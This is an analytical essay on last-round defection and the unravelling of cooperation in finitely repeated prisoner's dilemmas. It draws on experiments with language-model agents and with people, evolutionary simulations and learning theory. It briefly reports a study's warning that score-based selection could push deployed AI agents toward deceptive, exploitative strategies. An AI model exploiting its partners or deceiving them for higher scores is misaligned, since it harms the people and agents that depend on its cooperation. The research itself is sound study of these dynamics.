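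Requests to behave well had the opposite effect. When the prompt said "Be a saint", four of the five models cooperated after every outcome, even when the other player had exploited them, while Llama still retaliated. Pal and colleagues didn't test any of these requests in the game with exactly ten rounds, so we don't know whether a request to maximise points would make the models defect only in the last round or throughout.

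*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six model configurations in four games, including a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and told every model to maximise its own total points. In a single round, the newer models, among them Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, almost always defected. The older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

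Average payoffs across the four games rose from 7 percent to 59 percent of the way between universal defection and universal cooperation when the games were repeated, with an 80 percent chance of another round after each one. Changing that chance to 70 or 90 percent made little difference in the prisoner's dilemma. This is consistent with sensible play, because with these payoffs grim trigger can sustain cooperation at any chance of 50 percent or more. Tewolde and colleagues found that self-interest was the usual justification for cooperation in the models' written reasoning.

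Tewolde and colleagues did not test a game with a known last round, but their single-round results suggest that these models would defect in a round they recognised as the last. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, cooperated in 32 percent of last rounds in Affonso's ten-round games. The difference might come from the instruction to maximise points, the nine earlier rounds or the different games.

Smaller changes in wording can also affect the results. Pal and colleagues report that in an experiment by Akata and colleagues, GPT-4 defected in every round once the prompt mentioned even a very small chance of the game ending. GPT-4o did not react this way in Pal and colleagues' own tests. They also describe a study by Huynh and colleagues, who told four models that the game would last exactly ten rounds. The models' strategies depended strongly on whether the prompt was in English or Vietnamese and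 changed with the size of the payoffs.

### Which explanation fits?

A tolerance for small average losses fits the behavior of Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o well. Both defected in a single-round game, where cooperating lowers the average payoff by 2 points a round, and cooperated in the last of ten rounds, where it lowers the average by 0.2. A tolerance anywhere between those figures would produce both results. But such a tolerance doesn't explain why both models opened with cooperation when mutual cooperation earned no more points than mutual defection.

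A preference for returning cooperation could also explain their behaviour. By round 10 the partner has cooperated nine times, whereas in a single game there is no earlier cooperation to return. The later Claude models in Affonso's experiment may have such a preference. Affonso finds that they still refer to fairness and mutual benefit in the last round, and suggests that their training made them value cooperation for itself. Affonso also accepts that they may not apply backward induction to these decisions. The models' written reasons can't show which explanation is right, because they may not describe what determined the models' choices.

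Researchers could separate tolerance from preference by raising the temptation payoff and lengthening the game together, so that the gain from last-round defection, averaged over all rounds, stays the same. Only a model with a preference for cooperating should then switch to defection, once the total gain in points is large enough.

Overlooking the last round is a different kind of failure, and a reminder should correct it. Researchers could show a model nine rounds of mutual cooperation and ask for its tenth move, with and without a reminder that no more rounds follow. They could also ask it to calculate its score for each move before it chooses. If it correctly calculates that defecting would bring 32 points instead of 30 and still cooperates, it has not overlooked the gain. They could then tell it to maximise its own points, to test whether it cooperates only because the prompt leaves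 the goal open.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro evidently used the fact that round 10 was the last. That is enough to explain their last-round defection, but it doesn't show how far ahead they could reason. A better test would tell the model that its partner will certainly defect in round 10. A model that reasons one step further should then defect in round 9.

Imitation is the hardest explanation to rule out, because the texts that models learn from describe both tit-for-tat and defection in the last round. Renaming the moves L and R doesn't hide the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that their models did best in the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is so common in training data. A stronger test would use an unfamiliar story and unusual payoffs, and would let the model infer the last round from a cue such as a shrinking budget. A model should behave much as before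 if it understands the incentives rather than relying on familiar descriptions.

Affonso's published data could already provide part of the answer. The four prisoner's dilemmas all pay 3 for mutual cooperation, but their temptation payoffs are 4, 5, 6 and 7, so defecting against a cooperator in the last round gains 1 to 4 points. Comparing Claude Opus 4.6's round-10 moves across these games, using only opponents that cooperated in round 9, would show whether it cooperates less as the gain rises. The data include only 72 games for that model across all the cooperation games, so only a large change would be visible.

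## Does near-equilibrium cooperation survive further learning and selection?

When cooperation is an epsilon-equilibrium, it is stable in the sense that no player can gain much by deviating. This doesn't guarantee that play will return to cooperation after a disturbance, such as the arrival of a player with a different strategy. A small gain from deviating gives players only a weak reason to stop cooperating, but it doesn't bring them back once they have stopped, and each player who stops can give others a reason to do the same.

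### Unravelling in a population

Suppose a large population of agents meet in random pairs and play 10-round games with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each uses a cutoff strategy, which we can label by the number of rounds in which it is willing to cooperate. Grim trigger is cutoff 10, a player who defects only in round 10 uses cutoff 9, and constant defection is cutoff 0. The table gives the total for the player named on the left:

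| Player's strategy | Against cutoff 10 | Against cutoff 9 | Against cutoff 8 | Against cutoff 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff 10 (grim trigger) | 30 | 27 | 25 | 9 |
| Cutoff 9 | 32 | 28 | 25 | 9 |
| Cutoff 8 | 30 | 30 | 26 | 9 |
| Cutoff 7 | 28 | 28 | 28 | 9 |
| Cutoff 0 (constant defection) | 14 | 14 | 14 | 10 |

If everyone starts with grim trigger, everyone gets 30 points. A newcomer with cutoff 9 gets 32, so its strategy spreads. Cutoff-9 players then meet each other more often and get only 28 points when they do, but grim-trigger players get 27 against them. When a share x of the population uses cutoff 9, those players average 2 − x points more than grim-trigger players. The lead shrinks from 2 points to 1 as cutoff 9 spreads but never disappears, so cutoff 9 can take over completely.

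The same thing then happens one round earlier. Once more than half the population uses cutoff 9, a player does better by defecting from round 9 on (cutoff 8). In a population of only cutoff-9 players, a cutoff-8 player gets 30 points while the others get 28. When two cutoff-8 players meet, they get 26 each, while a cutoff-9 player facing a cutoff-8 player gets 25. Each completed step lowers everyone's score by 2 points, until all players defect from the start and get 10.

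Cooperation can only unravel gradually. Among grim-trigger players, the only deviation that gains anything is to defect for the first time in round 10. A player who always defects gets 14 points instead of 30, and constant defectors would outscore grim-trigger players only if they made up more than 94 percent of the population. Cooperation can therefore recover from a large influx of constant defectors, but not from one player who first defects in round 10.

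### How fast a 2-point advantage spreads

The speed depends on how scores determine which strategies multiply. Here are three possible rules, applied to a player who defects only in the last round and starts among grim-trigger players:

| Selection rule | 10-round game | 100-round game |
|---|---|---|
| Strategies multiply in proportion to their average score: generations to grow from 1 percent to half | About 76 | About 750 |
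| The top-scoring half replaces the bottom half with copies: generations to grow from 1 percent to half | 6 | 6 |
| One of 20 agents leaves at random and a copy replaces it, with higher scorers more likely to be copied: chance that one defector's strategy takes over | 8.5 percent | 5.3 percent |

Under the first rule, a longer game slows unravelling because 302 points against 300 is a smaller relative advantage than 32 against 30. The second rule uses only the ranking. If the scores contain no noise, every last-round defector ranks above every grim-trigger player, so defectors double their share each generation however long the game is. Under the third rule, there is a 5 percent chance that a strategy with no advantage would take over the population. In the 100-round game, chance therefore matters far more than the 2-point advantage.

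If each step makes defection start one round earlier, cooperation takes 10 steps to unravel fully in a 10-round game and 100 in a 100-round game.

*The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (Nachbar, 1989) reports simulations in which cooperation eventually died out, although populations could appear to settle down and keep partial cooperation for long periods. Nachbar later proved that cooperation goes extinct from any mixed starting population in two-round games, and Ross Cressman extended the result to games of any length, according to *Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Lindgren and Verendel, 2013). Both proofs leave out mutation and use replicator dynamics, in which a strategy's share grows if it scores above the population average and shrinks if it scores below.

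Cooperation also dies out only if strategies that can exploit it are available. Nachbar argued that cooperation did well in Robert Axelrod's simulation because the restricted set of strategies allowed cooperative equilibria and excluded the equilibrium of constant defection. In a simple example from Lindgren and Verendel, the only strategies are cutoffs 0, 5 and 10, and each is an equilibrium against itself. With the running payoffs, a cutoff-5 player gets only 24 points against grim trigger, so grim trigger is safe as long as nobody tries cutoff 9.

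### When mutation brings cooperation back

Lindgren and Verendel added mutation, which keeps introducing every strategy at a low rate. In one of their examples, a 10-round game, the payoffs are about 4 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 0.6 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating against a defector, after rescaling to set mutual cooperation at 3. The population started with full cooperation, which unravelled one round at a time. At a mutation rate of 1 in 4,096, cooperation did not return. At a higher rate, enough cooperative strategies built up among the defectors to make cooperation advantageous again, and the cycle repeated. They proved that with cutoff strategies alone, a population dominated by constant defection is stable whenever mutation is rare enough.

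They then added two kinds of strategy. A "Follower" defects in round 1 but switches to cooperation if the other player cooperated. A "Convincer" cooperates in the first two rounds whatever happens.

Followers can become more common in a population of constant defectors because the two behave identically in that population and earn the same. With the payoffs from the running example, a fully cooperative Convincer scores 27 points against a Follower who is just as willing to cooperate and 8 against a constant defector. A constant defector scores 10 against either. Convincers therefore start to spread once Followers exceed about 11 percent of the population. Cooperation then returns, but later unravels again.

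For some payoffs, this cycle continued however low Lindgren and Verendel set the mutation rate, and longer games widened that range of payoffs. But as mutation became rarer, Followers took longer to build up and cooperation took up a smaller share of each cycle. This recurring cooperation isn't stable in either sense, because play doesn't stay near it or settle there after a disturbance.

### What people learn over many games

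People go through a similar process when they play a series of finite games with changing partners, but early experiments gave seemingly conflicting results on whether experience makes them defect earlier or later. Selten and Stoecker reported in 1986 that the final stretch of defection began earlier as players gained experience. Andreoni and Miller found that the average round of first defection rose from 1.5 in the first ten-round game to 5.5 in the last.

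Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reconciled these findings by reanalysing data from five earlier experiments with 340 participants and running a new one. At first, many people switch between cooperation and defection. With practice they adopt cutoff strategies, so there are fewer erratic early defections and the first defection comes later on average. But among pairs that establish cooperation, it breaks down earlier and earlier.

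The new experiment had students at New York University play 20 or 30 games, each with a randomly chosen partner. There were two sets of payoffs and two lengths:

| T, R, P, S | Rounds | Grim-trigger share at which grim trigger matches constant defection | Cooperation in round 1, games 16–30 | Cooperation in the last round, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87, 51, 39, 5 | 4 | 100% | 19.5% | 3.2% |
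| 87, 51, 39, 5 | 8 | 41% | 57.1% | 4.0% |
| 63, 51, 39, 22 | 4 | 41% | 45.2% | 3.8% |
| 63, 51, 39, 22 | 8 | 19% | 88.2% | 3.0% |

The third column is Embrey and colleagues' main predictor of initial cooperation. It supposes that a player will meet either grim trigger or constant defection, and asks how likely grim trigger must be for cooperation to be worth trying. In symbols it is

(P − S) / [(N − 1)(R − P) + (P − S) − (T − R)].

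Embrey and colleagues chose the payoffs so that this figure would be the same in the two middle rows, although one game is twice as long as the other. First-round cooperation did not differ significantly between those two games. People therefore seem to cooperate more in longer games mainly because cooperation is more valuable there, rather than because backward induction is harder.

Grim trigger's epsilon doesn't predict this result. The gain from deviating from grim trigger, as a share of the benefit of cooperating throughout, is 38 percent in the longer of these two games and 25 percent in the shorter. Epsilon leaves out S, the payoff for being exploited, which matters to a player who is unsure whether a partner will cooperate.

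Unravelling was slowest in the game in the bottom row. The round in which cooperation most often broke down, excluding round 1, came about one round earlier for every ten games played. To see where this would lead, Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each participant and simulated 1,000 games. Cooperation in the first round remained common, but by the thousandth game it had fallen to 20 percent in round 4 and 1 percent in round 8. In the other three games, cooperation soon fell below 10 percent.

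The payoffs seem to explain much of the difference in speed. When Embrey and colleagues gave the harsher payoffs to simulated players fitted to the bottom-row game, keeping the game's length the same, cooperation fell below 10 percent in fewer than 50 games. In the bottom-row game, several popular strategies earned almost as much as the best one, so players had little to gain from switching to it.

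### Players who keep cooperating

A single laboratory session is too short to show whether slow unravelling eventually stops. *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mao, Dworkin and colleagues, 2017) therefore studied the same people online over 20 consecutive weekdays. The 94 who completed the experiment each played up to 400 ten-round games, with payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 1 and a new random partner for every game.

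Players began defecting earlier in the game over the first week, but Mao and colleagues detected no further day-to-day change after day 7. Overall cooperation stayed above 84 percent throughout the experiment. About 60 percent of players shifted towards earlier defection. The other 36 players rarely defected first, and from the second day on they earned significantly less than the rest.

A short calculation shows how such players can stop the unravelling. Suppose that 40 percent of players always use grim trigger and that the rest start defecting in round 8. One of the others considers two changes:

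- **Defecting from round 7.** This gains 2 points against the 60 percent who defect in round 8, and loses 2 against the cooperators. The average gain is 0.4 points.
- **Waiting until round 10.** This loses 2 points against the 60 percent, and gains 4 against the cooperators. The average gain is again 0.4 points.

If the 60 percent start defecting in round 7 instead, defecting a round earlier still gains 0.4 points, but waiting until round 10 now gains 1.2. The further cooperation unravels, the more a player can gain by defecting late again. Players should therefore end up with a mixture of cutoffs not far from the end. In the experiment, the less cooperative players first defected in about round 8.2 on average.

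Mao and colleagues also simulated players who keep updating their beliefs about others and usually choose the strategies that look best. Cooperation unravelled almost completely within 400 games without persistent cooperators, but was still stable after 4,000 games when they made up 40 percent of the population. The critical share was about 10 percent, which follows from the payoffs. Suppose everyone except the persistent cooperators always defects. Compared with always defecting, a player who cooperates until round 10 unless the other player defects first loses 2 points against each defector and gains 18 against each cooperator, so this is worthwhile if cooperators exceed one in ten.

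This is stability in the second sense, and it depends on players who don't respond to the incentive to defect. The simulation assumes that these players never change, so it can't show that real people would persist for 4,000 games. One participant who cooperated at first described giving up after repeated last-round defections, defecting first in round 10, then in round 9, then in round 8. Players could also have worked out that they kept meeting the same people, which may have encouraged them to cooperate.

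### When would agents ignore a small gain?

In the simplest case, developers retrain two agents after every batch of games to best respond to each other's current strategy. If both start with grim trigger in a 10-round game, the first retraining moves them to cutoff 9, where they play grim trigger through round 9 and then defect. The second moves them to cutoff 8, and after the tenth they defect in every round. Training against a mixture of partners can slow this decline. An agent that meets only cutoff-9 and cutoff-10 partners gains by moving from cutoff 9 to cutoff 8 only if more than half of them use cutoff 9, so keeping old cooperative agents in the training pool can halt the decline.

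Agents might also have a satisfaction threshold and look for a new strategy only if the possible gain exceeds a set amount. If the threshold is 2.5 points per game, two grim-trigger agents keep their strategies, because neither can gain more than 2 points by switching. Two cutoff-5 agents also keep theirs, for the same reason. The threshold therefore preserves whatever level of cooperation the agents have reached but doesn't restore a higher one.

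Cooperation may also fail when only one agent changes. If Bob starts to defect in round 10, Ann's total falls from 30 points to 27. She could get 30 by defecting from round 9 on, and this gain of 3 is above her threshold. A threshold that is high enough for two cooperating agents can therefore be too low once one of them defects.

Retraining costs can have the same effect as a threshold, but the relevant gain is the total over all the games an agent will play before its next retraining. Against partners that don't change, defecting in the last round gains 2 points per game, or 20,000 points over 10,000 games. Retraining may therefore be worthwhile for a widely used agent even if the gain from a single game wouldn't justify it.

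Noisy evaluation makes selection less reliable, but selection still favors agents with higher true scores on average. Suppose each agent's measured score has a standard error of 10 points and developers keep the higher scorer of each pair. An agent that gains a true advantage of 2 points by defecting in the last round would be kept about 56 percent of the time. Last-round defection could still disappear by chance in a small population, but it would spread over many comparisons in a large one.

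Developers could also favour cooperation in the last round by selecting pairs of agents by their joint score. Two grim-trigger agents score 60 points between them, but the total falls to 59 if one switches to cutoff 9 and to 56 if both do. Selecting individuals by their own scores favours defection in the last round.

### Selecting language-model agents by score

Cooperation in a population of language-model agents may start to unravel without any mutation, since some models already defect only in the last of ten rounds. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) warns that if deceptive strategies keep outscoring cooperative ones, selection could push deployed agents towards exploitation, whatever their original objectives. The study measured how three types of agent built on the model Kimi K2 scored against each other, then used replicator dynamics to calculate which types would spread.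 This method can predict which existing agents selection will favour, but not strategies that none of them uses yet.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes an experiment in which Vallinder and Hughes (2024) applied selection directly to agents playing a repeated donor game. Over ten generations, the top-scoring half survived each generation, and new agents wrote their own strategies after receiving advice from the survivors. Cooperation increased among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, did not reliably increase among Gemini 1.5 agents, and decreased among GPT-4o agents.

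These trends may not be due to selection alone. A model writing a new strategy may tend to make it more or less cooperative than the advice it received, even when survival doesn't depend on scores. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* adds a neutral control to separate this bias from the effect of selection. An experiment on last-round defection would need the same control, because a model that tends to write cooperative strategies could keep replacing the cooperators that selection removes.

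The size of the payoffs can also matter. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) simulated finite populations in which players imitate each other with some randomness, so larger payoffs strengthen selection. Constant defection was more common at the largest payoffs than at the smallest in all 80 settings tested. But the play of five language models resembled constant defection less often as payoffs rose. The models were not undergoing selection, so we can't tell from their response to larger payoffs which of them would survive it.

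### Learning that converges in endless games

Some learning processes provably lead to approximate equilibrium, which might seem to favour near-equilibrium cooperation. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, March 2026) proves such a result for an idealised model of reasoning agents. Each agent has a list of strategies that its partner might be using and updates their probabilities after every round. It then picks one of these strategies at random, weighted by probability, and plays a best response to it.

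The proof assumes that the partner's true strategy is on the list and that the agent can eventually distinguish it from any alternative that would call for different play. It also excludes certain games in which learning and optimising conflict. Under these conditions, for any positive epsilon, play eventually comes close to an epsilon-equilibrium of the rest of the game and stays close. Kang builds on a 1993 theorem by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer, which assumes that agents always choose exact best responses to their beliefs.

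Kang's theorem covers infinitely repeated games with discounting. It doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents will reach, and in the prisoner's dilemma that could be constant defection. Kang also proved that agents that predict only the next move and respond to it approach an equilibrium of the stage game, which in a prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection.

In the accompanying experiments, copies of the model Qwen 3.5-27B played a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 0 and −5, among other games. Each game lasted at least 200 rounds and, from then on, had a 75 percent chance of continuing after each round. With these payoffs, grim trigger can sustain cooperation if the chance of continuing is at least 40 percent, so cooperation could be an exact equilibrium throughout.

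With a known end, the same kind of convergence would work against cooperation. In round 100 of 100, only one round is left, and its only exact equilibrium is mutual defection. Agents might instead learn over many separate 100-round games, treating each game as one large decision. If their play eventually came within every positive epsilon of equilibrium, cooperation would have to become vanishingly rare. Near-equilibrium cooperation could last only if the agents stopped improving while still some positive epsilon away from equilibrium. For two grim-trigger agents with the running payoffs, that epsilon would have to be at least 0.02 points a round.
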